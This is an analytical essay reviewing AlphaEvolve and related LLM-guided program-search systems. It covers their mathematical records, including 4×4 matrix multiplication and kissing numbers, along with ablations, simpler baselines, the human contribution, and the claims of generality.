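Additions matter less because the method also works on blocks. One can cut a large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of smaller matrices and treat each of these as an entry. Multiplying two blocks is then much more work than adding them, and the same method can multiply the blocks in turn. If M(n) is the number of multiplications for matrices with *n* rows and columns, then

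M(n) = R × M(n/4), which gives M(n) = n^(log₄ R)

The standard method has R = 64 and an exponent of 3. Strassen's method, applied twice, has R = 7 × 7 = 49 and an exponent of log₄ 49, or about 2.807. AlphaEvolve found a method with R = 48, which lowers the exponent to log₄ 48, or about 2.792. For matrices with 4,096 rows, using the R = 48 method through six levels of recursion takes about 12% fewer multiplications than using the R = 49 method. Davis points out that theorists know methods with an exponent of about 2.37, though these are completely impractical.

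Novikov and colleagues add in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but that these do not correspond to decompositions of the tensor and nobody can apply them recursively. Shmuel Winograd's trick of 1968 shows how that can happen. It rests on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The product x₁x₂ depends only on a row of A, and y₁y₂ only on a column of B, so a program can compute each of these once and reuse it. For 4 × 4 matrices the total comes to 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. But the identity requires x₂y₂ to equal y₂x₂, which is true of numbers and generally false of matrices, so the trick stops working as soon as the entries are blocks. The number 48 was thus not new in itself. AlphaEvolve's method was the first with 48 that works on blocks and does not need an unusual number system. (In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor, an earlier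 DeepMind system built for matrix multiplication, had reached 47.)

AlphaEvolve found the method in search mode. It started from a standard program that begins with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the difference between the sum and T. The evaluator ran each evolved version from many random starting points and scored it on the lowest R it reached and how often it did so. It rounded every weight to a whole or half number, so that any success was an exact solution. Fifteen successive changes led to the program that reached 48. These included adding random noise, penalising weights far from whole or half numbers, and occasionally replacing weights with random values.

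Novikov and colleagues tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known number of multiplications in 38 cases, improved on it in 14 and fell short in two. Some examples:

| Sizes multiplied | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 4×4 by 4×9 | 104 | 108 |
| 6×6 by 6×6 | 153 | 156 |

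For larger matrices, the evolved programs often ran out of memory. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

A drawback of the 48-multiplication method was that its weights included complex numbers. Davis noted that one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the method might need 50 to 144 real multiplications for real matrices. He doubted it had much practical or theoretical value. Within weeks, Dumas and Pernet (2025) removed the complex weights in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Their change of coordinates leaves the tensor unchanged but turns the complex weights into fractions. The resulting method works in every number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. They did the same for the 3×4 by 4×7 case.

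Further variants followed in 2026, including *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, which reduces rounding errors. The University of Lille's online catalogue entry, *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, still lists 48 multiplications as the best known result. It gives the total operation count of the most economical variant, including additions, as about 7.4 × n^2.792. Winograd's refinement of Strassen's method needs about 6 × n^2.807, so the new method requires fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about a million rows. Davis's doubt about practical value therefore still holds, although the method no longer needs complex numbers, which was his other objection.

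### Spheres in eleven dimensions

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, as one can check with coins, and in three it is twelve. In eleven dimensions the exact number is unknown, but mathematicians have proved that it is at most 868. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, improving on the previous best of 592.

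In the scoring that Georgiev and colleagues describe, a program proposes a fixed number of directions, and the evaluator places a sphere in each. If the centres of two spheres are a distance *d* < 2 apart, the spheres overlap, and the evaluator adds 2 − *d* to a penalty. The search tries to reduce the total penalty to zero. The penalty falls slightly whenever a small adjustment reduces the overlap, whereas a count of valid spheres would not change until another sphere fitted completely.

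Computers round such calculations, so a tiny penalty does not prove that the spheres fit. Novikov and colleagues therefore converted the result into 593 points with whole-number coordinates and proved that it is enough to check one condition, namely that the smallest distance between any two points is at least the largest distance of any point from the origin. For points *x* and *y* with lengths |x| and |y|, the condition gives

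2(x · y) ≤ min(|x|², |y|²) ≤ |x||y|

The cosine of the angle between them is then at most ½, so the angle is at least 60°, the smallest angle at which two spheres touching the central one don't overlap. A computer can check all 175,528 pairs exactly.

Raising the lower bound from 592 to 593 spheres closed about 0.4% of the gap to the upper bound, and Davis asked how excited mathematicians would be about one more sphere. He found the earlier result more interesting, because Mikhail Ganzhinov's 592 came out of a general study of symmetric arrangements that also gave new records in 10 and 14 dimensions. Still, *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025), a survey of the field, includes 593 in its table of best bounds and calls it remarkable that AI helped produce the improvement.

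AI agents on EinsteinArena, an open platform where they post and discuss solutions, soon broke the record. They first reached 594 and then built on that arrangement to reach 604, as *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports. Takhanov and Yun (2026) give the same sequence of records in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports that the Station, another multi-agent system, then found exact arrangements of 604 and proved theorems about their structure. AlphaEvolve had shown that 592 was not the maximum, but its arrangement had at least eleven fewer spheres than is possible.

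### Two surveys of open problems

The first survey covered more than 50 problems, including the kissing number. AlphaEvolve matched the record on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20% and fell short on the rest. Tao and Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and advised on how to formulate them.

The improvements varied greatly in size. AlphaEvolve fitted twelve hexagons with side length 1 into a larger hexagon with side length 3.942, where the previous best was 4. On Paul Erdős's problem about how evenly two sets can overlap, it lowered the bound only from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

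Several of the records have moved again:

| Quantity | Previous figure in the first survey | AlphaEvolve, first survey | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 594, then 604 |
| First autocorrelation constant (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.5032 |
| Second autocorrelation constant (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.9016, then 0.961 |
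| Uncertainty constant (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | see below |

In the two autocorrelation problems, one slides a function across a copy of itself and measures the overlap at each position. The first problem is to make the peak of the overlap as low as possible. The second is to make the overlap as close as possible to a flat-topped block, which would score 1. On the second problem, Boyer and Li overtook AlphaEvolve with methods that follow the slope of the score. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It also arrived at slope-based methods, added some rules of its own, and reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps. On the first problem, the mathematician Damek Davis (not the critic Ernest Davis) tried many other optimisation methods and could not beat 1.5032.

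The first survey's claim of a record for the uncertainty constant, which comes from Fourier analysis, was mistaken. Georgiev and colleagues point out that earlier work had already brought the bound down to 0.32831, below AlphaEvolve's 0.3521. AlphaEvolve later reached 0.3216 with a different formulation, but other mathematicians had by then announced 0.3102.

The second survey covers 67 problems, some of them already solved, from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result on most and improved on several. One of the most complete successes concerns Kakeya sets. Take a three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime number and arithmetic wraps around at *p*. A Kakeya set is a set of grid points that contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. In generalizer mode,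 AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its size is

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

which for p = 13 comes to 697 of the 2,197 points. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so the gain lies only in the small remainder. The proof is more unusual. Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, proved the formula, and AlphaProof, another Google system, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaEvolve also found constructions in four and five dimensions, but the authors had to check those proofs by hand.

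In another case, AlphaEvolve exposed a mistake in the authors' reasoning. They believed they knew exactly which values satisfied an inequality about polynomials, and they used AlphaEvolve to confirm this. Its examples suggested that the true region was larger, and the authors realised they had overlooked the condition that the polynomial's roots sum to zero. They turned the numerical evidence into two conjectures, which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

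### Where AlphaEvolve fell short

The clearest failures are on problems with a known answer. The constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, which limits how far local averages of a function can exceed the function itself, is about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve's best example in search mode gave 1.5080. In generalizer mode it reached 1.5, or about 1.533 with hints from a relevant paper. On a problem about polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1, its results were comparable with some earlier ones up to about degree 40 and got worse at higher degrees. In a deliberately difficult test on the distribution of prime numbers, AlphaEvolve was not told what the problem was. It recognised the right kind of function and reached 0.938, while a nineteenth-century method gives 0.9926.

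In other searches, AlphaEvolve found no counterexamples to Sidorenko's conjecture about graphs, Crouzeix's conjecture about matrices, or several relatives of Sendov's conjecture about polynomials. These conjectures may be true, so the failures don't necessarily show a weakness in AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve's matches with known results also need careful interpretation. On several classical inequalities, it proposed the optimal function immediately or after one or two rounds. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the model recognising the problem and recalling the answer. Such recall is useful to someone who does not know the literature, but it is little evidence of the search's power. An improvement on a published record is better evidence, because the model cannot have read the answer.

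### Davis's doubts, and how far the second survey answers them

In June 2025 Davis was impressed that AlphaEvolve had succeeded on many more problems than FunSearch's original four. His main reservations were that he had seen no expert reactions suggesting that the new results mattered, and that the team had described only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record. DeepMind said it left out the others to avoid clutter, which Davis called a "lame justification". He asked for the full list, and for the human time, number of attempts and computing power behind each result. He also wanted to know whether the team had tried the kissing problem in other dimensions.

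The second survey, published later that year, largely meets the request for failures. Its authors say they report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched known kissing arrangements in some lower dimensions and set a record only in the eleventh. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, but the survey does not list the attempts and working hours for each problem, so nobody can calculate how much effort a typical success required. The authors are not independent judges, since Wagner helped to develop AlphaEvolve and Tao and Gómez-Serrano had advised on the first survey.

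Outside Google, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*. The problem is to fill a grid of *m* rows and *n* columns with as many ones as possible, such that no three rows and three columns have ones at all nine crossings. In three of 44 open cases, the best grid had exactly as many ones as a proved upper limit allows, which settled those cases. For 11 rows and 21 columns, for example, the maximum is 116. Each case cost less than $30. The system found the known answer in only four of seven further cases, so some of the 41 grids that fall below the upper limit could probably be improved.

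The second survey offers some of the expert judgement on significance that Davis found missing. Two of AlphaEvolve's constructions led Tao to write papers of his own. One concerned Nikodym sets, close relatives of Kakeya sets. AlphaEvolve had proposed a complicated construction, which Deep Think could hardly analyse and which was useful mainly as a starting point. The researchers simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability, and arrived at a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and any published one.

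### In what sense the results are superhuman

When AlphaEvolve sets a record, it has produced a better object than any that people had published. The results are superhuman only in this sense, and how impressive a record is depends on how hard people had tried before. Strassen's record of 49 multiplications had stood for 56 years, although many researchers had worked on the problem. By contrast, Bhan and colleagues believe that nobody had published explicit grids for the open cases they considered. We can learn little about human ability from a record there, except in the three cases where the grid is provably the best possible.

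The earlier record holders often used computers too, and some later overtook AlphaEvolve, as Boyer and Li did for a time. Georgiev and colleagues think experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with more traditional methods. In their view, AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but nobody had taken the time to look for. They do not recommend it for problems that need a deep new idea.

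Finding better examples is also only part of mathematics. AlphaEvolve did not choose the problems or decide how to score them. It found an arrangement of 593 spheres but could not show that 869 are impossible, which took a proof. The surveys did cover more ground than a mathematician ordinarily could. Four authors obtained competitive results on dozens of problems from several fields, most of which would normally have required a specialist to write a separate search program.

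## How much of the capability comes from the model, the search and the people?

Researchers usually measure what a component contributes with an ablation, in which they run the system without that component and see how far the score falls. The FunSearch and AlphaEvolve papers both include ablations, and in 2026 researchers outside Google compared similar systems with much simpler methods. These studies reached different conclusions, partly because they used different problems, models and budgets.

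### Removing parts of FunSearch

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran their ablations on a single task, the search for a full-size symmetric admissible set, which has 3,003 vectors of 15 entries each. They ran the full system and each reduced version five times, with up to about 2.5 million programs per run.

| Version | What changed | Runs that found a full-size set |
|---|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | nothing | 2 of 5 |
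| One example | each prompt contains one earlier program instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | all programs evolve in one population | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | every prompt contains only the user's starting program | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | the evolved code must output the whole ordered list of vectors | 0 of 5 |

These counts are too small to prove much. If the two versions were equally good and two of their ten runs succeeded, both successes would come from the full system 22% of the time. The average size of the best set is more informative. It was highest for the full system, and removing the skeleton or the evolution reduced it most. The version without a skeleton still used the hand-written greedy step that builds the set, so it removed only part of what people had supplied.

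The team also replaced Codey with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters. StarCoder found no full-size set in five runs, while Codey found two. StarCoder's sets were still large enough to beat the earlier lower bound on the cap set capacity.

Replacing the language model with random mutation made a bigger difference. The mutation program inserted random operations from a hand-picked list and deleted or altered existing ones. The researchers tried to tune it so that it could at least reproduce FunSearch's best programs, and kept finding operations they had to add by hand. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run fell at least 240 vectors short of full size.

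A set that falls 240 short still has 92% of the vectors. In the run that Davis described, the starting program was 1,161 short, so random mutation may have closed up to four fifths of the gap. The last part is the hardest to close, but random mutation still did better than the researchers expected, which they attribute to the skeleton and the evolutionary process. The comparison fits their view of the model as a source of varied programs with occasional good ideas. On this task, the choice of code model mattered fairly little, but results were much worse without one.

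In a further test, searching through programs gave FunSearch an advantage over CP-SAT, a conventional solver for problems with many constraints, but both methods got further with human insight. For each size of admissible set, the researchers ran 1,024 copies of CP-SAT in parallel for at least 50 hours each. Without hints, CP-SAT found a full-size set only for vectors with 9 entries, while FunSearch succeeded up to 12. CP-SAT reached 11 entries with extra constraints that an earlier researcher had worked out by hand, and FunSearch reached 15 once people had built the symmetry into its skeleton.

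### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on two tasks, fast matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, with three runs from different random seeds. On matrix multiplication they made five changes, one at a time:

- "No evolution" gave the model the same starting program every time.
- "No context" removed the problem-specific information from the prompt.
- A third version stopped AlphaEvolve from evolving its own prompts.
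- A fourth let it change only the loss function, the part of the program that measures how far a solution is from correct, instead of the whole file.
- The last used only a small model instead of the mixture of small and large ones.

On kissing numbers, Novikov and colleagues tested only the first two changes. Every change lowered performance, and they call each component's contribution significant. But they plot the results without stating the size of each drop, and three runs are few for ranking the components. The experiments do support the claim that, on these tasks, repeatedly asking the model to improve the starting program worked less well than building on earlier results.

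AlphaEvolve's small-model result contrasts with FunSearch, which gained nothing from larger models. One plausible reason is that AlphaEvolve's much richer prompts give a stronger model more information to use. The published ablations cannot confirm this, because they never vary the model and the prompt together.

### Cheap models, expensive models and more computing

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* adds a comparison with more runs, using a cheap model in 50 experiments and an expensive one in 20 on the first autocorrelation problem. The expensive model cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token, but the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach similar results. If the calls were of similar length, the cheap model's calls still cost roughly 7 to 15 times less in total. Twice as many calls also means twice as much evaluation,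 which partly offsets this saving, because every new program gets a fixed amount of computing time.

The cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in model costs. But on the harder problem of Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Georgiev and colleagues found that using only expensive models sometimes gave worse results than occasionally including a cheaper one. They suggest that a weaker model's proposals are worse on average but add variety. If so, a model's value in a search depends partly on which other models are used with it.

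They also varied the number of parallel search threads, which shared their best constructions, running 100 experiments with 2 threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10 and 10 with 20. Runs with 20 threads passed the old record much sooner than runs with 2, but used more model calls. The results were noisy and cover only one fairly easy problem. On that problem, at least, a user could save time by spending more on computing, without a better model or a new idea.

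### Simple methods on the same problems

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) uses two very simple methods to test how much evolutionary search adds when the model is already strong. The first, independent sampling, asks the model for many programs and keeps the best. The second generates 20 programs per round, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, and shows them to the model with their scores when asking for the next 20. It starts again after ten rounds. Unlike evolution, it does not favour high-scoring programs when choosing examples.

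AlphaEvolve is not publicly available as code, so Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, for comparison. They gave each method $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. All three used models from the Gemini 2.5 family and the same prompts, which contained little mathematical advice. Sampling in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Some of the results:

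| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling in rounds | AlphaEvolve, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation constant (lower is better) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation constant (higher is better) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| 26 circles in a square, total radius (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
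| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the set-up around the search matters more than the search method. They reformulated the uncertainty problem, in which the programs adjust the coefficients of a function, by allowing more coefficients and rescaling the function's parts to avoid rounding problems. All three methods then improved the result from 0.3521 to 0.3482. That gain is roughly 20 times the original search's improvement of 0.0002 over the earlier figure. When they restricted the circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods ended at the same lower total, 2.514.

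The prompt also affected the results. With ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing, which contains expert hints, the system found its best packing in all three runs, but with a plain prompt it did so in one of three. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because their author wrote them to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. When a comparison gives each system its own prompt, the difference in results may therefore come from the prompts.

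The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per problem, both methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sampling in rounds beat AIDE, a purpose-built system, on six, but independent sampling matched or beat it on only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran at the first attempt, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a step in which the model repaired its own errors. This feedback was essential, but it did not require an elaborate evolutionary system.

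These results weaken the case for complicated evolutionary search methods, but they do not show that the loop is unnecessary. Both simple methods rely on the evaluator to pick the best program, and sampling in rounds still builds on earlier programs. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem and did not rerun AlphaEvolve, whose budget is unknown and probably much larger. On the kissing problem, every method they ran fell at least 155 spheres short of AlphaEvolve's 593. They expect their conclusion to hold at higher budgets, and cite a later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

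Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, found larger differences between search methods. They compared their own open-source system, CodeEvolve, with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, using the same small open model, the same evaluation budget and three runs each. CodeEvolve had the best average on six of nine problems. For packing 32 circles in a square, the average sum of the radii was 2.938 for CodeEvolve, 2.849 for OpenEvolve and 2.532 for ShinkaEvolve. The comparison may have favoured CodeEvolve, because developers usually know best how to set up their own system.

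Their ablations support the same conclusion. In one version, they gave the model only the starting program and prompt each time. In another, they kept a basic evolutionary search but removed their additions, such as showing the model a program's ancestors and other promising programs. Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's reported result with 32 circles. With 26, the basic search needed more than twice as many evaluations to catch up.

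The choice of model may explain some of the disagreement. Assumpção and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder-30B for these tests, while Gideoni and colleagues gave their simple methods Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Qwen, ShinkaEvolve's best total for 26 circles was 2.61551. Independent samples from Gemini reached 2.632 without evolution. A good search may matter more when the model is weaker, but the two studies had different budgets and prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive. The stronger model is also not always the better choice. CodeEvolve with Qwen beat AlphaEvolve's figure for 26 circles after about 900 calls costing $6, while a Gemini mixture needed about 400 calls and $35.

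### What changes during a search

It is hard to tell from final scores how a search improved its programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined the full records of 121 runs. The runs covered four open-source systems (including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, but not AlphaEvolve), five language models, six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. Each run had 100 rounds.

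In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the model added were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. Half of these lines came back within about five rounds, and the share of repeated lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. This suggests that the systems devote part of the search to code they have already discarded, though some of the repetition may be harmless, since a deleted line can be useful again in a new context.

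A language model then sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. The most common was tuning, which means changing numbers such as a step size or the number of attempts. Changes to the program's overall structure were less common but more likely to raise the score, with odds about 1.55 times those of other edits. Edits that added an outside software library had the highest odds, at 3.58 times. That figure is less reliable, because this was the type on which the model's labels agreed poorly with those of human checkers.

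To see how much of the gain comes from tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program as a structure *s* with a list of adjustable numbers θ. In a program that packs circles by nudging them at random, the size of the nudges belongs to θ. Replacing the nudges with a method that calculates which way to move changes *s*. Their measure is

tuning gap = best score of the whole run − best score from tuning θ with *s* fixed

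A large positive gap means that the run found something tuning alone could not. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their settings with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for choosing which settings to try next. Tuning improved 22 of the programs, with only 24 evaluations each. The tuned program matched or beat the best score of the whole run in 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the two. In the most extreme case, the run ended at 0.521, and tuning a program from the middle of it gave 0.886.

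In these runs, an ordinary tuning method could have produced much of the improvement in the later rounds, but it needed a program to tune, which came from the language model and the earlier rounds. Runs of 100 rounds are also short compared with the thousands of samples AlphaEvolve uses, so a longer search may find structures that tuning cannot replace.

Pelleriti and colleagues also repeated the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new ones typically scored 76% as high as the original. They conclude that the improvement is broadly reproducible from the prompt. This is doubtful, because most records improve only slightly on the previous best, so a program that scores 76% as high as a new record may be worse than the one it was meant to improve.

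### What people supply

In all of these experiments, people still choose the problem, decide what counts as a good answer and interpret the result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied this human work. Over three months, 11 mathematicians from outside Google used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 210 per person, and several of them published papers on their results.

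An assistant based on a language model drafted the starting program and the evaluator from the mathematicians' description of the problem. One participant said that without it they would "have never really gotten anywhere". The drafts were often wrong or incomplete, so users tested them on a small scale and asked for corrections. Even users who typed only a short description benefited from the AlphaEvolve team's experience, because the assistant's instructions contained advice the team had built up over months, such as treating the kissing problem as a timed search instead of asking directly for an arrangement.

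Designing the score was often the hardest part. One participant was looking for a small number of hyperplanes (flat slices through a high-dimensional space) that together met a certain condition. The score rewarded only complete solutions, so it did not indicate whether an incomplete attempt was close. The participant asked about partial scores, and a member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested rewarding five hyperplanes that almost met the condition. The participant warned that in this kind of problem 99% is very different from 100%. The team member then proposed a high penalty for whatever the hyperplanes missed, so that complete solutions would still score highest and partial scores could guide the search. The search had already run with poor results, and redesigning its score took mathematical judgement.

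People also decided when to stop. Participants typically ran short experiments, examined pictures of the results and revised the set-up before starting a search that lasted days. They checked whether a rising score reflected real progress and looked for ideas that might work elsewhere. Bäuerle and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve to a scientific instrument that its users must learn to adjust.

The authors work at Google DeepMind, and their study has no comparison group, so it cannot tell us how much worse the results would have been with less human help. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better with an expert in the problem than with a non-expert, but they give no figures. Their experiment on Nikodym sets in two dimensions comes closest to an ablation of human advice. A Nikodym set is a set of grid points such that through every point of the grid there runs a line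 whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set small. For a grid with *q* points along each side, where *q* is the square of a prime, they ran the same search with and without a hint:

| Information in the prompt | Size of the sets AlphaEvolve found |
|---|---|
| No hint | q² minus a term of order q log q |
| A set of about q² − q^(3/2) points is possible | q² − q^(3/2), plus a term of order q log q |

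For q = 101² = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million and q log q is about 94,000. If we ignore the unknown constants, the hint allowed AlphaEvolve to leave out about eleven times as many points. The hint was only that such a set existed, which mathematicians already knew, and it did not include a way to build one. On an open problem, nobody can be certain that such a hint is true, although an expert may have a good guess.

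The credit for FunSearch's improved capacity bound is harder to divide, because people noticed the decisive symmetry in a program that FunSearch had found.

### Why shares of credit need not add up

The capability may not divide into shares such as 50% model, 30% search and 20% people. Suppose that a proposer writes some correct programs among many wrong ones but cannot tell which are correct, while an evaluator can recognise a correct program but cannot write one. Delivering a correct program scores 100, and anything else scores 0. Assume for simplicity that a program picked without the evaluator is always wrong. The two together can then score 100, but either alone scores 0, so there is no obvious way to divide the score between them.

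| Proposer | Evaluator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 |
| present | absent | 0 |
| absent | present | 0 |
| present | present | 100 |

The 100 points come from the combination of the proposer and the evaluator. Removing either one from the full system lowers the score by 100, which would give each of them all the credit and make the shares add up to 200%. Adding either one when the other is absent doesn't raise the score, which would give each of them no credit. All of these measurements are correct. We could assign 50 points to each component, but that split would be a convention, not a measurement. For the same reason, testing a language model alone may give a poor idea of what it can do inside a search loop.

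Components can also replace each other. Suppose a strong model scores 100 with a crude search, and a weak model scores 100 with a good search but 0 with a crude one. If we start with the strong model and the good search, we can downgrade either one and still score 100. Two separate ablations would therefore suggest that neither matters, although downgrading both would reduce the score to 0. Something similar may explain why Gideoni and colleagues, who used a strong model, saw little benefit from evolution, while Assumpção and colleagues, who used a weaker one, saw more.

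Assumpção and colleagues credit CodeEvolve's best results to the interaction of its components. When they showed the model a program's ancestors but no other promising programs, the system did not beat AlphaEvolve's reported result for 32 circles. It did beat that result when they showed the model other promising programs without the ancestors, and it did better still with both.

Researchers would have to test components in combination to separate such effects. AlphaEvolve's five ablations on matrix multiplication required six versions of the system, including the full one. Testing every combination of the same five components would require 32 versions, or 96 runs with three seeds per version. Varying the evaluator, the problem's formulation or the user's expertise would require still more runs.

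## Is the system general or narrow?

"General" can describe the language model, the framework around it, a single run of that framework, or the artefact that the run delivers. These differ greatly in breadth, as the work on 4 × 4 matrices shows:

| | In the matrix work | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | write code, summarise documents, answer questions on most subjects |
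| Framework | AlphaEvolve's prompt builder, program database and controller | improve programs for any problem that comes with a working program and an evaluator |
| Run | a search for programs that write matrix multiplication tensors as sums of few terms | nothing, unless someone replaces the evaluator |
| Artefact | 48 products, with the weights for combining them | multiply larger matrices, block by block |

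The language model and the framework around it can each be replaced. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve "model-agnostic", meaning that another language model could take Gemini's place. Assumpção and colleagues report that CodeEvolve, a different framework that can run on freely downloadable models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### AlphaTensor and the cost of changing the subject

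AlphaTensor is a useful comparison because DeepMind built it for the same tensor problem and trained it on nothing else. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search into a game for one player. The starting position is the tensor T. At each move the player picks three lists of weights and subtracts the rank-one tensor they define:

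S₀ = T, and Sₜ(i,j,k) = Sₜ₋₁(i,j,k) − uₜ(i) × vₜ(j) × wₜ(k)

The player loses a point for each move and aims to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. A game that gets there in R moves gives a method with R multiplications. In most interesting cases the player has more than a trillion possible moves at each step, so a neural network selects which to consider. Fawzi and colleagues designed the network's internal structure for tensors and trained it on its own games and on artificial examples made by adding up random rank-one tensors.

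A single AlphaTensor network covered all matrix sizes with dimensions up to five. For multiplying 4×5 by 5×5 matrices, it cut the number of multiplications from 80 to 76. The team also adapted the method to matrices with a special structure and to reducing running time on particular chips. AlphaTensor therefore had some breadth, but only for problems that fit the tensor game. According to Davis, DeepMind has conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end.

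AlphaEvolve used general-purpose language models, and it matched or beat the fewest known multiplications for every matrix size up to five in ordinary arithmetic. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reported that it had outperformed AlphaTensor, a specialized system, "despite being general-purpose", a phrase that also appears in the white paper. For 4 × 4 matrices, AlphaTensor remained better only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

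This does not show that general systems beat specialised ones. AlphaEvolve came three years later, and nobody has compared the two on equal budgets. Its run was also specialised, since the starting program was already a standard method for decomposing tensors, and evolution adapted it further. The systems differ more clearly in how much work it takes to switch problems. To move from matrix multiplication to the kissing number problem, AlphaTensor's developers would have to invent a new game and train a network on it, while an AlphaEvolve user would write a new starting program and evaluator.

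### What the two sides are counting

Google DeepMind (2025) said AlphaEvolve showed promise "across many areas". In the company's May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues write that it is becoming "a versatile, general-purpose system" and list results from many fields. In genomics, AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. A neural network for electricity grids had found a workable power flow in 14% of cases, and AlphaEvolve raised that to over 88%. It also suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones.

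Companies now use AlphaEvolve for demand forecasts, warehouse routes and game servers. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, say that every user supplies the same two inputs, a seed program and an evaluator. The retailer Coolblue, for example, used an evaluator that scored forecasts over 7 and 28 days, with a strict penalty for predicting too little demand. After 200 iterations, its forecast error had fallen by more than 5%.

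Davis wrote that a *Nature* headline's description of AlphaEvolve as "general-purpose" was "the exact opposite of the truth". The objection also applies to DeepMind's own use of the term. Of the 13 records that DeepMind had described by then, seven were in elementary geometry, five in real analysis and one in combinatorics. Davis quoted Simon Frieder's comment in *Nature* that AlphaEvolve will probably apply only to the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can pose as problems to solve through code. He granted that AlphaEvolve works on far more problems than FunSearch did.

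Some of the people closest to AlphaEvolve describe similar limits. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* says that AlphaEvolve is "not a general-purpose solver" even within mathematics, because it looks for objects with good numerical properties and does not prove statements about all objects. Google Cloud tells customers that AlphaEvolve cannot start from a plain-language description or from code that does not work, and that it is unsuitable for linear programming and similar problems, where existing methods give exact solutions.

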